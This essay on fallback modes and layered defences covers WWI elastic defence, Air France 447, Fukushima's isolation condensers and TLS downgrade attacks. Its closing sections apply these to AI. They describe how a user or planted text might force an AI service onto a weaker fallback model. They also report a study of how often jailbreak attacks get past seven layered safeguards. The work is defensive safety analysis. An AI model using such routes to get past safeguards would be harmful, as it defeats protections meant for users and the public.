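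In attack, the Germans preferred to avoid this kind of handover. French and British commanders had tried sending fresh troops through the leading ones after each objective. The German manual for the 1918 offensives instead required the leading units to keep going without relief, because changing over would lose time and momentum. Lupfer notes that these units suffered severe losses as a result. Experienced planners evidently preferred an exhausted unit to a handover in the middle of an attack. They must have thought handovers were dangerous, although they had not measured the danger and were thinking about lost speed as much as lost safety.

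### What elastic defence achieved

Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, defines a successful defence as one that preserves as much of its own force and territory as possible and inflicts heavy losses on the attacker, for as long as possible. These aims often conflict, and elastic defence deliberately gave up some territory to achieve the others. By the winter of 1917 the Allies had gained little ground and suffered heavy losses, and Germany was still strong enough to plan an offensive.

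The battles near Arras in April 1917 show how much defence in depth depended on reserves. On 9 April the British attacked after firing nearly 2.7 million shells along an eleven-mile front. The German Sixth Army had deployed in depth, which avoided slaughter on the scale of the Somme, but its commanders had left the counterattack divisions too far back, and artillery support for the counterattacks came late. The British took their first objectives. Ludendorff sent Lossberg to reorganise the defence, who moved reserves forward and arranged faster artillery support.

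When the British attacked again on 14 April, the battle went much as the manual intended. In one corps sector, battalions that set out at 5:30 a.m. were back at their starting line by 8:00, and their leading units had lost two-thirds of their strength. In another, two British battalions lost everyone except their headquarters staff.

Better handovers were not the only difference between the two defences, which the same army mounted on the same part of the front five days apart. The British attack on 14 April was also smaller and had more limited aims, and some of the ground favoured the Germans more than before. The comparison does show that on 9 April the German defence had depth and reserves but still lost its forward positions because the reserves arrived too late. The French had exposed the same fault at Verdun the previous December, two weeks after the manual appeared. The German commanders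 there also kept their reserves too far back, and the high command dismissed two of those commanders.

Other famous successes of elastic defence are harder to interpret. On 16 April a French offensive under Robert Nivelle collapsed in front of the German battle zones, with machine guns firing on the attackers from every side. But the Germans had captured Nivelle's plans, and his barrage advanced faster than his infantry could follow, so a shallower defence might also have stopped the attack.

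In October 1917 the British adapted by making shallow attacks with limited objectives, a method often called "bite and hold". They stopped before going deep enough to trigger the larger German counterattacks. The Germans then put more men in the forward lines, which only increased their casualties, and later went back to holding those lines thinly. A fallback that depends on a trigger can do little about an opponent who stays just below it. The drawback for the British was that each attack took only a small piece of ground.

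At Cambrai in November 1917, the British made a surprise attack with massed tanks after a very short bombardment. They got through the German zones with few casualties but couldn't bring up supplies and reinforcements quickly enough. Ten days later, eleven German divisions counterattacked, and the fighting ended with the lines almost where they had started. The zones had failed to stop the attack, but crossing them and continuing the advance took long enough to give the Germans a chance to recover.

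The British copied the German system that winter from captured documents. Lupfer argues that they missed its central idea, because they paid too little attention to counterattack units and did not change their training or command structure to suit it. When the Germans attacked on 21 March 1918, they took about 140 square miles in a day, while the British and French had needed 140 days to take 98 square miles on the Somme. Of about 38,500 British casualties on the first day, 21,000 were prisoners, which suggests that many units had been cut off rather than destroyed.

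The defence failed partly because it was a poor copy of the German one, and partly because the attackers had learned to exploit the connections between units. Their bombardment lasted only five hours and targeted headquarters, command posts and telephone links as well as guns and trenches. Helped by fog in the valleys, small groups of infantry then went round the strongpoints and left later units to deal with them. A strongpoint that could still fight was of limited use if nobody behind it knew where the enemy had gone. Layers that depend on messages to bring in the next one have a weakness that testing each layer separately doesn't reveal.

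The shallow defences of 1918 did worse than the deep ones. In May, the French general Duchesne ignored an order to place his troops in depth and massed them in the forward trenches. The Germans advanced twelve miles in a day, helped by bridges that the French had failed to destroy. Later German attacks made much less progress against French units deployed in depth.

Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, finds that for more than a century, well-supplied defences with depth, concealed forward positions and reserves have rarely collapsed quickly, even when tanks led the attack. He cites Kursk in 1943, the British Goodwood offensive in Normandy in 1944 and Basra in 1987 as examples. Fast breakthroughs, such as those in France in 1940 and the Sinai in 1967, usually happened only when the defender lacked some of these advantages.

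In September 2022, Ukrainian forces took less than two weeks to retake more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv region, where the Russian defence was thin and had little support. In the same campaign, they made limited progress for over a month against deeper Russian positions in Kherson. In a later essay, Stephen Biddle also credits a deep Russian defence with stopping a Ukrainian summer offensive, according to the Saltzman Institute's summary, *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*.

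This is good evidence that such defences are hard to break through, but it doesn't show how much depth adds on its own. Troop quality also differed, since Russia had put its better units in Kherson and lower-quality ones in Kharkiv. Deep elastic defences are difficult to run, so skilled armies are more likely to manage them, and those armies would probably do better with other methods too. Biddle says the balance of skill and motivation has often been the best single predictor of the outcome. In all his cases, depth also has to be combined with reserves and supplies, and he doesn't claim that a deep defence would hold without them.

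The defence put a heavy burden on Germany even when it worked. It needed thousands of junior leaders who could act without orders, at a time when heavy losses had left the army short of them. Units that badly needed rest had to train for the new methods and dig new positions. In early 1917 the Germans also gave up exposed stretches of the front to occupy better ground, which freed troops for counterattacks but let the Allied press present the move as a defeat. An army can accept losing territory if it saves fighting strength that matters more. That trade may not be possible when protecting a secret or a dangerous recipe, because a defender can't take back what an attacker has already learned.

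### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), traces the crash to a brief loss of reliable airspeed data and the crew's response to it. The aircraft switched to its fallback for this fault as designed.

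At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate the aircraft's speed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, handing the aircraft to the co-pilots without warning.

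The flight controls changed at the same time. On an Airbus, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick, following a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift. The loss of consistent speed data moved the aircraft into alternate law, which removed this protection. A stall warning could still sound, but the pilots now had to prevent a stall themselves.

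The BEA lists the failures that followed. The pilot flying made inappropriate control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for handling it. The other pilot noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. Neither recognised that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and after it stalled they never worked out what had happened. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots did not mention it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the trouble began, when the aircraft had already stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first wrong readings.

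The handover was dangerous mainly because its trigger also weakened the people taking over. The autopilot disconnected because the speed data had become unreliable, and the pilots then had to fly with the same data. The same fault, a shared cause in the previous section's terms, also removed the automatic stall protection at that moment. Testing the pilots on a clear day with good instruments would have overstated how well they could act as a backup.

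BEA describes the fault as a temporary inconsistency between the measured speeds, but its consequences lasted until the crash because the aircraft's path had already changed and the crew didn't understand why. A step down to a lower mode can therefore do harm that outlasts its cause. Returning to the higher mode isn't enough if whoever took over has meanwhile put the system into a state it must first recover from.

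The switch to manual control did not make the crash inevitable. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the fallback might well have worked if they had recognised the situation and followed it. Most of the chain of events BEA identified concerns what the crew did after the switch. Its recommendations therefore cover pilot training, cockpit design and arrangements for relieving the captain, as well as certification and equipment.

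The BEA studied other cases in which A330 and A340 aircraft temporarily lost reliable airspeed data in cruise. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes had deficiencies and, according to AVweb, had begun replacing them two days before the accident. The European aviation regulator had also analysed icing events but decided not to make the replacement compulsory. The inquiry into one crash can explain why this crew lost control, but to estimate how dangerous the handover was, we would also need to know how many crews had gone through it and how many had kept control.

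### Fukushima and the closing valves

Each of the five levels in the IAEA's nuclear safety scheme is there in case the previous one fails. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a single flood damaged several levels at once.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded the site. Almost all the equipment and power sources that should have started in an accident stopped working, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2011), an interim report by TEPCO, the plant's operator. Some of this equipment protected the core and some limited the damage if the core melted, but much of it depended on electricity. The flood was a shared cause of failure, as in the beta-factor model. Reactor Unit 1, however, had a cooling system in which water and steam could move without electricity.

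The system was called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of cool water, condenses, and returns to the reactor by natural circulation, so the condenser needs no pump. The American Nuclear Society explains that the steam line normally stays open while the return line stays closed. When pressure in the reactor rises too high, valves on the return line open and cooling begins. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours before somebody has to refill it.

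The isolation condensers seem an excellent fallback for a plant without power, and at first they worked. TEPCO reports that they started automatically at 14:52 and brought the reactor pressure down. Operators closed them at about 15:03, and the pressure rose again. *Analysis of isolation condenser behavior at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi*, a simulation study by the Japanese nuclear safety organisation JNES, reproduced the pressure and water level for about the first hour by assuming the condensers cooled as designed. The water stayed near its normal level for about 50 minutes, until the tsunami came.

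The condenser could run without electricity, but its valves needed power to move. Some of those valves also served to isolate the system, since a broken condenser pipe could let radioactive steam escape from the reactor. An automatic interlock closed them when the control system lost its direct-current (DC) power. Without that power, the controls might not detect a broken pipe, so the cautious choice was to assume that one had broken.

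When the flood cut the plant's power, this safeguard against leaks helped shut down the cooling that protected the reactor from overheating. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves were almost completely closed after the loss of AC and DC power, and that the condenser did not work from then on. TEPCO says that the two valves inside the reactor's containment had not fully closed, but that nobody knew how far open they remained. The two accounts are compatible if the valves were nearly shut.

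Calling the valves "fail closed" or "fail safe" would hide this conflict. Closing them would isolate a broken pipe, but it would also block a means of cooling the reactor. The right default depended on which danger was greater at the time, which the interlock could not detect. Closing the valves would have been sensible if the pipe had broken and other cooling still worked.

Fail-safe signals also made it harder for people to understand what was happening. TEPCO estimates that a main steam pipe rupture alarm after the earthquake was false. The instruments had lost outside power, which produced the same closing signal as a real rupture would have. A system designed to respond to any loss of information as if the worst had happened may act safely, but operators then can't tell from its alarms whether the worst has actually happened.

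More than two and a half hours after the flood, some DC power briefly returned, and indicator lamps showed that two of the valves outside the containment were closed. At 18:18 an operator opened them and confirmed that the condenser was producing steam. The steam then stopped, possibly because the isolation signal had closed the valves inside the containment, where the operators couldn't check them. At 18:25 the operator closed one of the outer valves again. The cooling system had been back in use for only seven minutes, partly because the operators could no longer tell what state it was in.

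Investigators disagreed about whether the tsunami explains everything at Unit 1. TEPCO calls it the direct cause of the accident, though the company had an interest in blaming an exceptional flood. The independent commission set up by Japan's parliament said it couldn't rule out an earlier small leak of reactor coolant, partly because workers had noticed water leaking near the condensers. The JNES simulation supports TEPCO's account of the early response, since the measured pressures and water levels fit a system working as designed, but a close fit over the first hour doesn't exclude every small leak. The interlock would have closed the valves after the loss of DC power whether or not there was an earlier leak.

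The ice over the Atlantic and the flood at Fukushima set off fallbacks that their designers had expected to need only rarely. That rarity would not have protected them against someone who could produce the trigger at will, as attackers have done with network protocols that fall back to weaker security. An opponent can also avoid the trigger, as the British did in October 1917 when they took what ground they could without setting off the German reserves. A designer who expects an opponent has to ask both how easily that opponent could force a fallback and how much they could gain without triggering one.

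## Network protocols that were forced to fall back

When someone logs in to their bank, the browser and the bank's server first agree on how to encrypt the connection. They use a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), which replaced SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) in 1999. Both programs usually support several versions so that they can communicate with older software. In a downgrade attack, an attacker on the network between them pushes them into a weaker version than they would have chosen. The user can still do everything as before, but with less protection.

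### How two computers choose a version

The browser starts an exchange called a handshake by sending the newest protocol version it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are sets of algorithms for exchanging keys and encrypting data. The server picks a version and a cipher suite that both support. The two computers then work out shared secret keys, and each sends a short code calculated from those keys and the messages so far. If someone has altered a message on the way, the codes shouldn't match, and the connection fails.

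Some old servers had a bug that made them drop the connection when a browser announced a protocol version they didn't recognise. Browser makers didn't want users to lose access to those sites, so after a failed handshake the browser retried with an older version, and if necessary with a still older one. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), a Google security advisory, calls this the "downgrade dance".

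The browser couldn't tell whether a connection had failed because of an old server, a poor wireless signal or an attacker, so anyone able to disrupt traffic between the two computers could make the browser step down to an older version. The codes at the end of each handshake protected only that handshake against tampering. They didn't protect the handover to the next one, because every retry was a new handshake in which the browser itself announced the older version.

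### Three old modes that survived

In *This POODLE bites*, published in October 2014, Möller and colleagues announced an attack that used browsers' retries after failed connections to push them down to SSL 3.0. That protocol was almost 18 years old, but nearly all browsers still supported it. An attacker who forced a connection down to SSL 3.0 could recover some of its encrypted contents, such as the cookies that keep a user logged in. They concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suites left and no reasonable workaround.

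The announcement gives no estimate of how many servers still accepted SSL 3.0. Google began testing a version of Chrome without the SSL 3.0 fallback the same day, although it expected the change to break some sites. It hoped to remove SSL 3.0 from its client software within months. In 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, deprecated the protocol.

Two more attacks in 2015 exploited encryption that was weak by design. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong cryptography, so SSL and early TLS included "export-grade" modes with keys of at most 512 bits. Many servers kept these modes for compatibility after the restrictions ended.

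In *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto*, Bhargavan dates the first of these attacks, FREAK, to March 2015. FREAK exploited export-grade keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016) report in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* that about a quarter of web servers still supported export-grade modes, which had been obsolete since 2000. The affected browsers and other client programs did not request these modes, but a bug made them accept the weak keys anyway.

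Logjam followed in May and affected Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. In March 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned 539,000 encrypted sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4%, about 45,000, still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). Modern browsers never chose this mode themselves, but the server's signature didn't specify which cipher suite its key belonged to, so a browser could accept an export-grade key as an ordinary one.

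About 92% of the sites that supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman used one of just two prime numbers, mostly because they ran the same web-server software with its default settings. Adrian and colleagues needed a week of computation to prepare for each prime, and could then break an individual key exchange in about 70 seconds. Thousands of separately run sites were therefore exposed to a common-cause failure, and an attacker had to do most of the computation only once for each prime.

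Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short keys. David Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. That suggests a large drop from 8.4%, but the earlier figure was for popular sites and the later one may cover a wider group. Both figures measure how many servers were exposed, so we can't use them to estimate the number of attacks.

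### Repairs, and what each one proves

The first repair still let browsers retry with an older protocol version, but had them add a signal to each such retry. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) defines the signal and is an IETF standard, RFC 7507. The paper's first author is the Möller who announced POODLE. If a server receives the signal and supports a newer version than the browser announced, it ends the connection with an alert.

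The signal indicates that the browser supports a newer version than it announced. The alert means that the server does too, so the fallback was unnecessary. Neither shows whether an attacker caused the fallback, because a network fault produces the same alert. After the alert, the browser should retry with its newest version. If the handshake succeeds despite the signal, and the server follows the standard, then the server doesn't support anything newer. Servers that predate the standard ignore the signal, so a successful handshake with one of them doesn't show whether it supports a newer version.

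The signal can also shut out legitimate users while servers are being upgraded. Suppose a company has upgraded five of its site's ten servers. A browser reaches an old server, which drops the connection because it doesn't recognise the new version. The browser retries with the older version and the signal, but reaches an upgraded server, which rejects the fallback as unnecessary. Moeller and Langley therefore recommend upgrading all the servers with the new version switched off, and switching it on only when no old servers remain. They also allow browser makers to leave out the signal when a new version has just come out and the previous one is still safe enough, because a slightly weaker connection may be better than none.

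TLS 1.3, specified in RFC 8446 (Rescorla, 2018), has a downgrade marker that doesn't rely on the browser labelling its retries. In every handshake the server sends a number that is normally random. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to an older version, it must replace the last eight bytes of that number with a fixed marker. Trusted Firmware's *Add downgrade protection mechanism*, a change to an open-source TLS library, illustrates this rule. If a browser that also supports TLS 1.3 receives the marker, it breaks off the connection, because the two should have used TLS 1.3. The marker would appear by chance only once in $2^{64}$ handshakes.

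An attacker can't simply erase the marker, because it is part of the server's random number, which the server signs in older versions when it uses Diffie-Hellman with a fresh key. Older handshakes that exchange keys with RSA lack this signature, so the marker protects them less well. The marker also helps only if the server sets it. A report in Mozilla's bug tracker describes a test in which a server failed to do so for TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

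TLS 1.3 also fixes a circular dependency in the older handshake. The codes meant to expose tampering depended on keys from the key exchange that the two sides had just negotiated. An attacker who could push both sides into a weak enough exchange, as in Logjam, could work out the keys and forge the codes. This was a little like Air France 447, where the fault that triggered the switch to manual control also made the pilots less able to take over.

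In TLS 1.3, the server instead signs a record of the handshake, including the browser's offers and its own choice, with a long-term key that does not depend on the key exchange. A valid signature proves to the browser that the server received the same offers the browser sent. The codes at the end of the handshake let the server confirm that whoever holds the shared keys saw the same handshake, but the server can't identify that party unless the user's computer also proves its identity.

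The last repair is to remove the old mode so that an attacker can no longer force the two sides into it. Disabling SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops POODLE. Logjam was harder to fix in the browser. Browsers already did not request the export mode, so their makers had to make them reject any key that was too short.

Removing an old mode can take many years. The later RFC 8996 deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and retired the fallback signal. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) replaced the 2018 standard in July 2026. In January of that year, the IETF's *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts* still listed a proposal to deprecate obsolete key-exchange methods in TLS 1.2. Removing a mode while people still depend on it will cut some of them off.

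### A definition of downgrade resilience

Cryptographers had analysed many of these protocols before the attacks, but mostly one mode at a time. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that this can miss an attack that changes which mode the two sides use. They formally define what a protocol must do to prevent such attacks.

Let $c_I$ be the settings of the computer that starts the connection and $c_R$ those of the computer that responds. Let $\operatorname{Nego}(c_I,c_R)$ be the mode they would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade secure if, whenever a computer completes a handshake with its intended partner, the mode it uses satisfies

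$$\text{mode} = \operatorname{Nego}(c_I,c_R),$$

even when an attacker can read, block and change the messages. More precisely, the attacker may have only a negligible chance of causing any other result, and the guarantee applies only to specified pairs of settings. For example, it may require the server's signing key to be secret and its signature algorithm to be strong.

The definition of downgrade security covers only completed handshakes, so an attacker can still block the connection entirely. A downgrade-secure protocol fails closed when someone tampers with the negotiation.

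The table gives the results for the protocols Bhargavan and colleagues analysed. IKE sets up keys for virtual private networks, ZRTP does so for encrypted internet calls, and SSH lets users log in to remote computers.

| Protocol | Downgrade secure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SSH version 2 | Yes, if the server requires users to log in with a public key | Both sides sign all the messages that determine the mode |
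| IKE version 1 | No | The authentication codes don't cover the option the responder chose |
| IKE version 2 | No | The responder signs its choice but not the list of options it received |
| ZRTP | No | The final check leaves out the protocol version and some options |
| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Not in general | The server's signature leaves out most of the negotiated settings |
| TLS 1.3, Draft 10 | Only in part | The signature protects the cipher suite, but an attacker can still force an older version |
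| TLS 1.3, Draft 11 | Yes, for the browser, under stated conditions | The server reveals its newest version and the signed record continues across retries |

Bhargavan and colleagues designed two repairs with the developers of TLS 1.3, and draft 11 of the protocol included both. They proved that if both sides use the repairs and fresh Diffie-Hellman keys, a browser that also supports older versions is as well protected against downgrades as one that supports only TLS 1.3. A browser can therefore keep an old mode for old servers without making its connections to new servers easier to downgrade. But if both sides accept a completely insecure mode, no cryptographic check can stop an attacker from forcing them into it, so at least one side has to remove it.

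Some negative results have qualifications too. An attacker may have to break a weak key exchange before attacking IKE version 2, and most ZRTP programs don't include one of the vulnerable modes. The analysis also separates FREAK from the other attacks, because a browser that accepts a mode its own settings exclude has a software bug. Even the best-designed negotiation can't guarantee much if the software doesn't follow it.

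Adding protection to an existing protocol can create new weaknesses. Bhargavan and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to prevent TLS downgrades, in which the browser put the number of the newest version it supported inside an encrypted message. Klíma and colleagues found that many servers revealed whether that number matched the one the browser had sent unencrypted, which gave attackers a way to decrypt messages.

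### Revocation checks that fail open

A downgrade attack forces a system into a weaker mode, but sometimes an attacker can make it skip a check altogether. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's private key, they may be able to impersonate the site, so the authority revokes the certificate before it expires. Browsers traditionally checked for revocation by querying the authority's server during the connection. If they got no response, they generally continued anyway, which is known as failing open.

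Browser makers had good reasons to accept a certificate when they couldn't check whether it had been revoked. The certificate authority's server may be overloaded or offline, or a hotel's wireless network may block it until the guest logs in. If browsers failed closed, a fault at one large authority could make thousands of healthy sites unreachable, and an attacker could cause the same disruption by flooding its server with traffic. Most missing answers have innocent causes, and few visitors ever encounter a stolen certificate. Users who often saw false warnings might also learn to ignore them.

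The browser's check for revoked certificates often fails exactly when the user needs it. To use a stolen certificate against someone on a public wireless network, an attacker has to control that person's traffic, and can therefore also block the browser's request to the certificate authority. If one check in a hundred failed by accident, the browser maker's records would show the check working 99% of the time, but it would never work against this attacker.

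The check can still help against an attacker who has taken over the route to the website but not the user's own network, because that attacker may be unable to stop the browser from reaching the authority. It also catches revoked certificates that nobody is using for an attack. The best default depends on which of these cases matters most, as it did with the valves at Fukushima.

Later designs avoid part of the dilemma by getting the answer before the connection or by a different route. A browser maker can send users a list of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker can't block a check against a stored list, although they may block updates to it. A website can instead attach a recent statement from the authority that its certificate is still valid. If the certificate requires that statement, the browser can safely reject a connection without it, since the website was supposed to supply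 it. Authorities can also issue certificates that last only days, so a thief soon has to obtain a new one. These methods make it easier to fail closed because fewer innocent faults leave the browser without an answer.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A user can trigger an AI service's switch to a fallback model by typing something that sets off a classifier, much as a network attacker can force a protocol downgrade by interrupting a handshake. After a protocol downgrade, the password or message the attacker wants is still there, behind weaker encryption. But someone trying to misuse an AI model usually wants the model's own abilities, and the fallback model has fewer of them.

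That difference matters most for harm that requires rare expertise. If only the main model could help design a dangerous new pathogen, a user who forces a switch to a weaker model makes their own task harder. The difference matters less for simpler harms such as fraudulent emails, which a weaker model may write just as convincingly.

The comparison with POODLE is much closer when both models can do the task. If the fallback model is older and has weaker training against misuse, or if fewer classifiers check its replies, an attacker might deliberately set off the classifier to reach it. The developer would then have switched the attacker to a less guarded model that can still do the task. Testing only the fallback model's abilities wouldn't reveal this problem.

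The difference may also disappear when an AI agent can access someone's files or send messages for them. An attacker may want those files, which remain available after the agent switches to a weaker model. The attacker could in principle trigger the switch by planting text for the agent to read, and would gain from it if the weaker model is easier to mislead. As in an attack on a TLS connection, the attacker would then be between two honest parties. A developer could reduce this risk by withdrawing some of the agent's permissions whenever it switches models.

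Software developers can recreate the browser's old retry behavior without the AI company's help. To ensure that customers always get an answer, a developer may have a program send any refused request to another model, perhaps one from a different company. The company whose model refused has no control over the second model's safeguards. Even if that company carefully restricts its own fallback, the program can still fall back to whichever model will answer.

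The protocol repairs only partly carry over to AI systems. A signed handshake works because the browser and server cooperate to detect interference. When the user is the attacker, the AI company has no honest partner to compare records with. When an outsider has planted the trigger, a notice that the model has changed does help the user, but it is weaker evidence than the TLS marker, which proves that both sides could have used the newer version. The notice doesn't establish whether the switch was justified.

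An AI service can't meet the definition of downgrade security by ignoring what outsiders send, because a classifier has to react to the content of a conversation. But Bhargavan and colleagues also prove that an attacker can't downgrade a computer if every mode its settings allow can securely authenticate the other side. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to test every model a conversation can reach, with the permissions and classifiers it would have after the switch, assuming the attacker can choose which model answers.

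## Measurements of whether AI safeguards fail together

Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Voting works best when the versions rarely make the same mistake. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions from one specification, and ran every version on a million test inputs.

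If version $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of the inputs, and the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j).$$

The first product is the probability that no version fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. If each of the 27 versions failed on one input in a thousand, for example, at least two would fail together on about 345 of the million inputs. The real versions were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than the formula predicts.

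A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that this can happen just because some inputs are harder than others, which is also the source of the covariance in Littlewood and Strigini's formula. These differences in difficulty also make it hard to measure whether two AI safeguards share a weakness, because both may fail on the same requests only because those requests are hard to stop.

### Reading a correlation between two safeguards

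Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven jailbreak defences with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which defences failed on which request. The study first appeared in August 2026, and a revised version with better controls reversed some of the findings.

The table shows the first version's results for two of the defences, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text and an activation probe. Each defence was used alone, and the attack was tailored to it.

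| | Probe failed | Probe held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter failed | 58 | 8 | 66 |
| Filter held | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Under the product rule, both defences would fail on about 45 of the 100 requests, since $0.66 \times 0.68 \approx 0.45$. They actually failed on 58. The correlation coefficient $\varphi$ expresses this excess on a standard scale:

$$\varphi=\frac{0.58-0.66\times0.68}{\sqrt{0.66\times0.34\times0.68\times0.32}}\approx0.59.$$

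A value of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the two defences fail on exactly the same requests. This is the same quantity as $\rho_{12}$ in Eslamimehr's formula for two layers. It can reach 1 only if both defences fail equally often. For one pair in the study, with failure rates of 66% and 35%, the highest possible value was 0.53, so the measured 0.35 was about two-thirds of the maximum.

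### Seven safeguards around one small model

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. The table lists how often each of two automated attacks obtained a harmful answer against each of the seven safeguards. These rates come from the revised version, which repeated every attack three times.

| Safeguard | How it works | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded |
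|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable-looking text | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks odd surface patterns | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal states at an early stage | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | Reads them about halfway through | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |
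| Perturbation check | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate AI model to judge the request and reply | 3% | 19% |

In the first version of the study, the guard model failed on only one request in 100, too few to measure correlations with its failures, which left 15 of the 21 possible pairs. In those pairs, the correlation $\varphi$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, and every pair failed together more often than the product rule predicts, by up to 17 percentage points. The two probes had the highest correlation. They failed together on 58% of requests, compared with the 41% expected if their failures were independent. Both probes read the same model's internal states, so a shared blind spot seemed a natural explanation.

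The revised version adds a control to test that explanation. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguard. Because the attack involves chance, it didn't succeed on exactly the same requests each time, but the runs correlated at 0.62 on average. In the revised data, the correlations for the fifteen pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the control average, which is less than the 0.094 range of the control's three estimates. The failures of two different safeguards were therefore no more correlated than the successes of repeated attacks on the unprotected model.

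An earlier version of the work also had a flaw that could inflate the correlations. Some attacks shared the same stream of random numbers, so when two safeguards had no effect, the attack produced nearly the same result against both.

The safeguards still fail together far more often than the product rule predicts, but this seems to be due mostly to the requests and the model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each request succeeded without any safeguard, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. By this measure, 71% of the association reflects how hard each behaviour is to elicit. A second method, which estimates how much correlation difficulty alone would produce, gives 83%. The first method gives 48% for the second attack and only 34% for Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model that refuses far more readily, so the 71% shouldn't be assumed to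 hold generally.

The cause does not change how many attacks get through, but it affects what a developer should fix. If two probes share a blind spot, replacing one could help a great deal. If the model answers certain requests too easily, replacing a probe may help little, and the developer might do better to train the model on those requests.

Some uncertainty comes from deciding which answers count as harmful. An AI grader made most of these judgements, and when it graded identical material twice, its verdict on success or failure changed in 4.7% of cases. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and found harmful answers more often than the AI graders did. The main finding still holds with those labels, since no pair of safeguards correlated more strongly than the control. However, the finding then depends on one person's judgement in the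 cases where the graders were least reliable.

### When a layer does nothing

Safeguards can also appear correlated because they block nothing. In another test, Alotaibi and Ahmed tried every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so both let through exactly what the unprotected model would have answered. Their correlation was 1.00, which on its own would suggest a perfectly shared weakness. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

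The filter did stop every prompt from a different, less natural-looking kind of attack. The middle probe caught 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none after the attack had adapted to it. A developer who had tested these layers only on plain requests or older attacks would have thought they worked.

The guard model's strength also depended on the attack. It was the best layer against the first attack, letting through 3% of attempts, but it let through 19% of attempts by the second, even though the second tried only about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. Every other safeguard did better against the second attack, as we'd expect with so many fewer prompts.

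Correlations are least informative about the strongest safeguards. In the revised data, the guard model's correlation with every other layer was at most 0.11, but that was because it blocked nearly everything, leaving few failures to compare. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests even without a safeguard, and the three estimates of the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell from those data whether any pair of layers failed together more than chance and difficulty would explain. Commercial systems that rarely fail would pose the same problem.

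### Putting the layers together

The full stack let through 2.3% of attempts, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that the guard model let through alone. Because the guard model provided nearly all of the protection, the other six safeguards are a better test of whether layers fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently, gives a joint rate of about 14%. When tested separately, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by about seven percentage points.

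The first version had found the opposite. Its separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get past all six layers, but no attack on the assembled stack succeeded. The researchers warned at the time that this result came from one search with a limited budget. In the revised version, they calibrated the safeguards differently and gave each attack a stronger starting point. The first search seems to have missed attacks that would have worked.

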